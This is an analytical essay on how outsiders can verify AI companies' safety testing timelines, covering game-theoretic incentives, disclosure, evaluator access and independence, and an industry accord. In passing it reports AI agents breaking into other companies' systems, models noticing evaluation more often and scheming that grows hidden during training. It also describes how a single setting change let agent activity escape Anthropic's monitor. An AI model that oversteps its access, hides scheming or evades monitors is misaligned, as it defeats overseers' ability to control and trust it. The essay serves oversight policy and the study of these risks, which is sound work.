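AI companies test their own models before releasing them and largely decide what to publish about the tests. Outsiders see the released model and usually a safety report, often called a system card. They may never see the evaluation timeline, which covers when testing began and ended, which version the testers had, and whether staff were already using the model by then. Without it, they may struggle to tell a company that cut its tests short from one that ran them in full.

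### When safety testing is a prisoner's dilemma

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes investment in safety as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all invested, but each expects to do better by holding back. Being first with a new kind of system can bring customers, data and scarce researchers, but careful testing takes time. If every company tests less to get ahead, they finish in about the same order as before, with riskier products. To cooperate, companies only have to keep their investment in safety above an acceptable level, and they can still compete on everything else.

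Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the testing game.

| Factor | Meaning | Payoff in the testing game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to cooperate | – |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation pays well | 1 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | −0.5 |
| Low advantage | Defecting against a cooperator gains little | 1.5 |
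| Shared downside | Mutual defection is bad for both | 0 |

These payoffs create a true prisoner's dilemma. Firm A gains 0.5 by cutting its test whatever firm B does, so trust makes no difference in a single round.

Now suppose a firm that cheats alone gets only 0.8, because customers or courts penalize it for an unsafe product. Testing in full is then better for A whenever it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 71%. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. The firms no longer need a threat to make them test, but each needs good reason to believe that the other is testing. If a firm that tested alone also got more than 0, both firms would test whatever they expected the other to do, and there would be no dilemma. Askell and colleagues think that drug companies don't race to the bottom because regulation,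 liability and the market make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

It is uncertain which of these games AI companies are playing. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but admit that this may be wrong, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. Public statements don't resolve the uncertainty. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rivals soon voiced support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Companies would say this in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games everyone prefers mutual restraint to mutual haste.

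In either game, a company needs evidence of what its rivals do. Askell and colleagues argue that openness is critical for reputation to stabilize cooperation. They also warn that there may be no clear line between cooperating and defecting, because companies invest in safety to different degrees and may invest too little without realizing it.

### What a safety report reveals about the testing behind it

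Suppose a company can test a new model for six months or for ten days, and publishes a safety report either way. The report describes the tests and gives the scores, and ten days may be enough to produce both. Suppose outsiders find something alarming in 10% of reports after six months of testing (q = 0.10) and in 11% after ten days (p = 0.11). To cancel a temptation of 0.5, the penalty for an alarming report would have to be 0.5/(p − q), or 50, which equals the company's payoff from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation. A company that tested for the full six months would still face that penalty after one release in ten. If the two kinds of report are equally alarming, no penalty can deter the company from shortening its tests.

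A longer test may produce a more alarming report because it gives testers more time to find faults. Outsiders who punish companies for reporting faults therefore reward short tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, avoided this mistake when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported undesirable behavior, because this suggested that the company would also catch worse behavior. It added that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behavior, because they might have learned to hide it.

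Outsiders can also wait to see whether a model does harm. Suppose that cutting a test short raises the chance of releasing a serious flaw from 1% to 3%, that one serious flaw in five causes harm that people notice, and that investigators trace a quarter of those cases to the company. A traceable scandal would then follow 0.05% of releases after a full test and 0.15% after a short one.

A scandal would be fairly good evidence of a cut test, since it is three times as likely after one. But scandals are so rare that grim trigger would deter cheating only if δ were at least 0.9985, so the company must expect to make about 670 releases. If the harm takes years to appear, the company must be even more patient. Askell and colleagues point out that some harms from AI, such as a loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to any one company.

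### Which version, and from what date?

Reporting only the number of days of testing can also mislead. Suppose staff begin using an early version of a model on 1 March. Testers receive a later version on 1 May, and the company finishes the final version on 1 June and releases it on 10 June. The company can truthfully say that it tested the model for 40 days before release. But testers had the final version for at most nine days, and staff had used the model for two months before testing began.

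OpenAI has tested *checkpoints*, which are intermediate versions of unfinished models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders who have neither version can't tell who is right.

A model used inside a company can do harm before the public sees it. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan was commenting on incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Chan thinks the incidents suggest that published evaluations may not have reflected the settings in which companies used the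 models.

The gap between internal and public models can be large. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* uses a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models led the public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index. A timeline that started at public release would miss this period.

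A useful rule would have to be precise, as one proposal shows. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company should first file a *hash* of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so the company can't later swap in another version unnoticed. Staff could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a minimum number of days had passed, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. Annawang notes that the clock could instead start at the first checkpoint, at the final one, or at any checkpoint similar enough to the one released.

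### Why careful companies may stay silent

A company that tests for six months seems to have a strong reason to say so. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument, which implies that the company will disclose this and that its less careful rivals will then have to disclose how long they test.

Suppose companies test for anywhere between 0 and 180 days, with every length equally likely, and customers value a company by how long they think it tested. If all the companies are silent, customers assume the average, 90 days. Every company that tested for longer gains by publishing its figure. Customers can then infer that the silent companies tested for less than 90 days, with an average of 45, so companies that tested for more than 45 days publish too. The average for those still silent falls to 22.5 days, and the process continues until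 customers assume that a silent company did no testing.

This process is called *unravelling*. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if disclosure is free and truthful and everyone knows the company has the information. If companies keep their timelines private without losing customers, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

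**Disclosure may be costly.** Rivals could learn from a timeline when a model first existed and how quickly a company moves from training to release. Lawyers could use it as evidence after an accident. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. In the example, suppose publishing costs a company as much as it would gain if customers credited it with 30 more days of testing. Companies that tested for less than 60 days then stay silent, because customers credit a silent company with 30 days, and a company that tested for 60 would be left with the equivalent of 30 after the cost of publishing. If the cost is worth 90 days or more, nobody publishes.

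Smith explains that firms also tend to withhold good news when it encourages competitors to produce more. News of a long testing period could likewise help a rival that learned of it early enough to release first.

**Customers may doubt that there is anything to disclose.** In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would affect the share price but not future earnings. In the model as Smith presents it, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

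Suppose that 20% of companies have no usable record of how long they tested. Customers then assume that a silent company tested for 56 days, so companies whose records show less than that stay silent. Even if only 1% lack a record, companies that tested for less than 16 days can hide this by staying silent. AI companies may test many checkpoints over many months, so some plausibly never recorded a single start date. A rule that defined the start date would make it less believable that a company has no record.

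Outsiders may be unable to check what a company says about its evaluation timeline. Dye (1986) notes that the results in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. If any company can say "six months" and no outsider can check, customers have no reason to believe the claim, even when it is true.

**Customers may not use the information.** Unravelling requires customers to reward longer testing and penalize silence. Askell and colleagues argue that most customers can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they can't adjust how much they will pay for it. Customers may also not know how many days of testing a new model needs.

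The first two explanations best fit companies with short tests. Under both models, a company that tested for six months should still publish, unless the cost is very high. Its silence is easier to explain if nobody could verify the figure or if customers wouldn't care. In either case, outsiders can learn little from its silence about how careful it was.

Smith also points out that firms disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Managers may want a reputation for candor, or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. An AI company might likewise publish an unflattering timeline, but only if it expects to gain from candor or lose from silence.

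### What companies and evaluators have said about testing times

The best-known figures on testing time came from insiders. On 11 April 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarized a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3. Some had less than a week, and one current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

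The Financial Times's sources also described less thorough testing. OpenAI had committed to specialized tests for dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests require custom data, outside experts and fine-tuning, which is extra training of the model. The newspaper found that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

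The report is credible evidence that some testers had much less time, since it draws on eight people's accounts and OpenAI's reply gave a reason why less time might be enough. It is weaker evidence that the tests were worse, because faster tools and less thorough testing would both shorten them. Two models are also too few to show a trend. Outsiders learned of the change because insiders talked to a newspaper, and competitors and customers can't count on that happening for every release.

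When OpenAI announced a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, it said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system. At the general release, it called this its "most extensive evaluation period yet". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company tested safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. It also says an automated search for prompts that would defeat the safeguards used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia GPU.

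These statements indicate how much work went into testing, but not how long it took. A thousand of those chips would take 29 days to do 700,000 hours of work, and ten thousand would take less than three. "Most extensive" could mean the longest testing period, which should then exceed the six months reported for GPT-4, or it could mean the largest number of tests. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose what to put on it, and AI companies can likewise choose what to disclose about their tests.

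Outside evaluators are sometimes more precise about what they tested than about when they tested it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, says that OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. Readers can therefore tell whether METR had the right version, but the report doesn't give the start date or length of METR's access.

Other evaluations do come with dates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two broader risk assessments, from February to March and from August to October 2026. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research, another evaluator, will work inside OpenAI for four months. From this, outsiders can learn how long the evaluators will have access, but not how long staff or customers will have to wait before using any particular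 model.

Some evaluators may get no time with a new model at all. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models to test. This would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### Is a longer test a better test?

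Even a complete and accurate timeline might not be very useful, because the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality. A team with good tools may learn more in a week than a poorly equipped one does in three months. A small update to a familiar model needs less testing than a new design. A long test may also mean that the company kept finding problems.

The tests themselves are imperfect. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are of much use beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Extra weeks of such testing may not make a model much safer.

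However, test length can deter companies from cutting corners even if it doesn't measure quality, as long as short tests are sufficiently more common among careless companies than careful ones. Suppose 20% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones finish within 30 days. Careless companies are then four times as likely to have a short test, which makes test length a far better signal than the safety reports in the earlier example.

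Padding weakens this signal. A careless company can run a week of tests, leave the model idle for a month and report five weeks of testing. If half of the careless companies with short tests did this, the ratio would fall from four to two. If three quarters did, reports of short tests would be equally common in both groups, and outsiders could learn nothing from them.

But padding takes time, and companies cut tests largely to save time. Suppose that 0.4 of the temptation of 0.5 comes from releasing earlier and 0.1 from saving staff and computing costs. If every company has to wait 90 days however it uses them, a careless one can gain only 0.1. With a detection probability of 0.1 and no false alarms, the δ needed for cooperation then falls from 0.83 to 0.5.

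This is a reason to prefer a fixed minimum, like the one annawang proposes, to letting companies choose their own dates. Companies could still waste the time, though, and the minimum would give them no reason to test for longer. Outsiders would learn more from a timeline that also stated how many people did the testing, how much computing they used, what they tested for and which version of the model they had. Each of these details can mislead when a company publishes it alone, but faking all of them takes nearly as much effort as doing the work.

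### What rivals learn from a timeline

Another objection is that openness can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

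A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than shortcuts.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the team gains sex/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the added risk costs it x/n. The two effects balance when

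**s = µ/(en),**

or at full safety if this is more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues show that if every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its margin over the second team, divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Close races are the most dangerous, because a small shortcut could put the second team ahead.

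Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in all three cases, but sharing information is sometimes safer than keeping it private. In the last row, where shortcuts matter more than skill and the teams are less hostile, the risk is lower when teams can see each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

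*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports part of this concern. In the experiment, people chose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Falling behind drove people toward unsafe choices. A company that learns it is behind may react the same way.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn about capabilities but never about one another's precautions. They also race only once, so no team can respond later to a rival that took too many risks. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful about revealing how advanced a new system is, but it doesn't show that companies should hide how long they tested it. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

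When companies can respond to one another, seeing each other's progress may reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by *pacing*, or developing no faster than safety research allows. But each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a lag, so a firm that speeds up can build a lead before its rival knows to respond.

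To see how much the lag matters, suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. A year of development at top speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 40% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions then give these limits.

| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
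|---|---|
| Below 10% | none |
| 11% | about 6 months |
| 15% | about 3 years |
| 20% or more | any |

Transparency makes the most difference when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low, the firms race even when they learn of each other's progress almost immediately, and if it is high enough, they hold back for fear of disaster even without monitoring. Shortening the lag before each firm learns of the other's progress makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

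The two models reach different conclusions about visible progress mainly because companies can respond to it in only one of them. Armstrong and colleagues' model applies to a short final sprint after which nothing can be undone. Fudenberg and Koh's applies to a longer contest in which companies can still speed up or slow down. A company that expects the sprint to begin soon has less reason to worry about later retaliation, so neither secrecy nor openness is safe at every stage.

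A published evaluation timeline would reveal some of both kinds of information. The start date of testing shows that a model existed by then, and the number of days shows how much time the company allowed for precautions. If the company kept the dates private until release, when rivals can examine the model anyway, evidence of a shortened test would arrive only after staff had used the model, perhaps for months. An auditor who received the dates before release could confirm that the company had waited the required time without revealing what the company was building.

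Seeing a rival's precautions can also be dangerous, because firms in the testing game punish a cheat by cutting their own tests. A visible defection therefore leads to more untested products. Askell and colleagues describe a similar spiral, in which one company trusts others less and they trust it less in return. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. If those companies had responded to the news by shortening their own tests, they would have punished OpenAI by putting the public at greater risk. Customers, insurers or regulators could penalize the company responsible without making anyone else's product less safe.

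## What outside evaluators of AI companies can see, and what follows from their findings

An auditor who knew when a model's testing began and ended would not have to infer its length from the results. Few outside evaluators have had that much information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most have tested models through an external interface before release. Such tests can find dangerous behavior, but they reveal little about how carefully the company looked for it. Even an evaluator who sees more will deter a company from cutting corners only if the findings can be disclosed and somebody acts on them.

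### What each kind of access exposes

Anyone can test a model once the public can use it. METR lists three reports it produced without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and twelve it produced in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic.

A serious flaw in a released model is some evidence that the developer tested it badly, but a full test can miss flaws too. Suppose that 10% of models still have a serious flaw after a full test and 20% after a cut one, and that outside testers find half of these flaws. They will then find a flaw in 5% of the fully tested models and 10% of the others. To cancel a temptation of 0.5, the penalty for each finding would have to be 0.5/(0.10 − 0.05), or 10. Suppose instead that an evaluator can read the test records, and so catches 90% of cut tests while wrongly accusing 1% of honest companies. The penalty then needs to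 be only 0.5/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.56.

Testing a model before release lets the company fix what the evaluator finds, but the evaluator may have very little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work, according to NPR. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Because the standard asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions, outsiders know how long SecureBio had. The disclosure doesn't cover how long OpenAI's own tests took.

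More time with the finished model wouldn't reveal everything, because a model's behavior can change during training. When OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, the model's rate of mentioning in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that some kinds of scheming can increase during training and then stop being visible. An evaluator who receives only the final version can't tell whether the company saw warning signs in an earlier one.

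An *embedded assessment* gives evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the company's offices. METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabelled the activity, so the system no longer monitored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone with only the model, or only a written description of the monitoring, would probably have missed it.

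| Access to | Corner-cutting it can expose | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | Serious flaws that the company missed or left in place | How long the company tested, and whether staff used the model first |
| An unreleased model | The same flaws, while the company can still fix them | How the company uses and monitors the model internally |
| Internal systems | Safeguards that don't work as described | The reasons behind a decision |
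| Documents and incident records | Weak or missing tests, unreported incidents, early approvals | Anything that nobody wrote down or that the company withholds |
| Staff | Procedures that exist only on paper | Anything that staff are afraid to mention |

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see records such as test transcripts, logs of internal use and decisions to deploy a model. An evaluator could use these to work out when staff began using a version of a model and when anyone first tested it for safety. Companies have a legal reason to be wary of sharing such records. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company's incident reports could become evidence in the same way.

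Embedded evaluators may also find that the access they agreed to is not enough. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI extended their time on site from two days to six. But the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

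A company that knows the date of a visit can also tidy up beforehand. Unannounced visits are one remedy, although companies would have to arrange security and access at short notice. Charnock and colleagues would rather have evaluators stay permanently, because companies' internal systems change quickly and new problems can go unexamined between visits. The American nuclear regulator does this, with at least two inspectors stationed at each plant.

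### What a company can keep out of a report

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the team would check for confidential information, not approve conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It can freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that is now public.

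OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still considers the arrangement an excellent step forward and supports testing how outside evaluation works before adding a formal oversight role.

Outsiders depend on METR most for the conclusions that OpenAI could have blocked. Other researchers can check claims about the public model, but not claims based on OpenAI's internal records. If those records had shown that OpenAI cut its tests short, METR might not have been able to report it.

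OpenAI set similar terms for GPT-5 a year earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, but they needed OpenAI's approval to publish if they had tested it before release.

A company's right to block reports does less damage when outsiders know which companies have been evaluated. Suppose that half of all companies invite an evaluator, that 30% of evaluations find something serious, and that companies block all of those reports and no others. Outsiders then see reports from 35% of companies. If evaluations are secret, 23% of the remaining companies are hiding a serious finding, and outsiders can't tell which ones. If evaluators announce each evaluation when it begins, outsiders can infer from a missing report that the company blocked a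 serious finding.

Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause under which the company could block publication of the findings, but the purpose and dates of the engagement would still become public. They also warn that disclosing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security if people took it as evidence that the company's practices were adequate.

Their own recommendation is stricter and would let the company remove only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, not findings that are merely unfavorable. The evaluator would also say whether the omissions affected the conclusions. The Hugging Face investigation had looser terms, which let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement, although the published report did explain how much the redactions mattered.

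### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution more accurately once factories stopped choosing and paying them. AI companies still mostly decide who may examine them. NPR reports that Anthropic announced an embedded partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. The two companies did not address the potential conflict of interest in their press releases.

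METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and don't charge it for all the computing power it uses. METR has acknowledged that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs a company's permission to see that company's next unreleased model, much as auditors under Gujarat's old system needed a factory's permission to do the next year's audit.

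*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. The companies ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some companies funded organizations that helped evaluate them. The study could trace only disclosed funding.

Companies could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators, as in Gujarat, but there are few evaluators to assign. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide. People with the necessary skills have often worked with one another or for the companies.

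Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. Some senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before accepting work from a bank they supervised. A waiting period gives evaluators less reason to write a lenient report in the hope of being hired, but it may also make evaluators harder to recruit.

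Some people may distrust an evaluator even if it is independent of the companies. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials were skeptical of the groups best suited to the work. Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". An evaluator may therefore have to convince officials that it isn't hostile to the industry, as well as convincing critics that it is independent of it.

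### What staff can safely tell an evaluator

Staff can tell an evaluator whether people follow the written procedures and whether managers pressed them to finish a test early. A company that makes staff afraid to talk can close off this source without denying anyone access.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

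Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak says the reason given for the firing was "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Korbak added that talking to METR was part of the job, and believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being criticized for talking too much to outside safety organizations, and took this to imply a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denied.

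OpenAI replied that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also said that OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company.

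Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or how. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. Korbak's account is first-hand evidence of what OpenAI said at the dismissal, but weaker evidence of its motives.

Other staff who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator would get them dismissed have a reason to avoid frank ones altogether. This effect may not depend on who is right about the dismissal. A penalty meant for leaks then also deters permitted disclosures, just as a price war punishes firms that did not cheat. The three researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissal had already had such a chilling effect.

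Written rules on what staff may discuss with evaluators would reduce the uncertainty. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that agreements with evaluators should preserve any applicable whistleblowing rights and protect evaluators from legal action over work within the agreed scope. Staff could then speak more freely, but evaluators would still have to check what staff told them against records and systems.

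### How often companies respond to a finding

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined whether AI companies act on outside evaluators' findings. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, including 211 adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 met their predefined criteria for significant risk.

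They then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%.

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 findings, because a company can fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without mentioning who found the flaw. Anthropic, for example, acted quickly on some of the serious problems that METR found in its monitoring. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have dealt with 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%, and the study's result would be the same. The study also covers only published reports, so it leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and companies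 then solved.

Reputation, however, depends on the public response. If a company fixes a model without announcing it, the model is safer, but customers and rivals can't tell that company from one that did nothing. The 86% figure is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can see than of how safe the models are.

Governments did not make up for this. The Belfer Center study documents some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

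Giving evaluators good access can achieve much less if customers and regulators rarely act on the findings. Suppose an embedded evaluator would notice 80% of the tests a company cuts, the company can block half of the findings, and customers or regulators act on one published finding in five. The chance that a cut test leads to a penalty is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. Even if there are no false alarms and the penalty is the loss of all future cooperation, a company with g = 0.5 will test in full only if its δ is at least 0.86. If the company can't block findings, the threshold falls to 0.76. If it can still block half of them but customers or regulators act on every published finding, the threshold falls to 0.56.

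In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other tools, including common standards of measurement, a way to tell the right people about failed checks, and a duty to fix what is wrong.

Charnock and colleagues propose that the company make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to each report, and publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. Serious problems that remain unsolved would then go to the board or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones would eventually go to a government body. A board can overrule a safety manager who plays down bad news, but this helps only if its members are independent and willing to impose costs on the company.

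### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump. It calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026).

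The accord to "self-police" AI development, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalties, and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to.

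The accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

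It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by a January deadline. But if the audit itself has no deadline, evidence that the company cut a test before a release could arrive long after that release. If the company also controls how quickly the auditor gets access, it can delay the evidence further, and a penalty it can keep postponing will not deter it.

The table below compares the accord with two of METR's arrangements and with the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues.

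| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Payment | What the company can block | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models | METR acts on its own | None | Nothing | The company may ignore it |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI and METR agree | No fee, but access and free use | Conclusions that depend on non-public information | METR's note on its terms mentions no required response |
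| The September accord | The company hires an auditor | No rule on fees | No rule on publication | A board committee oversees repairs, without outside penalties |
| Charnock and colleagues' recommendations | The company hosts an independent evaluator | None that depends on the result | Narrowly defined sensitive information | The company publishes a plan, and serious cases go to the board |

None of these arrangements gives access to a company's internal systems to an evaluator that the company did not help select. The accord would come closer if the task force, or a common fund that the companies could not control, assigned the auditors. It could also require each auditor to publish a short statement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that every evaluation produce a public statement of what it covered, its overall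 result and its limitations, while the company and an oversight body receive the full report. Such a statement could give the dates of the company's tests without revealing how they worked.

### What the law requires

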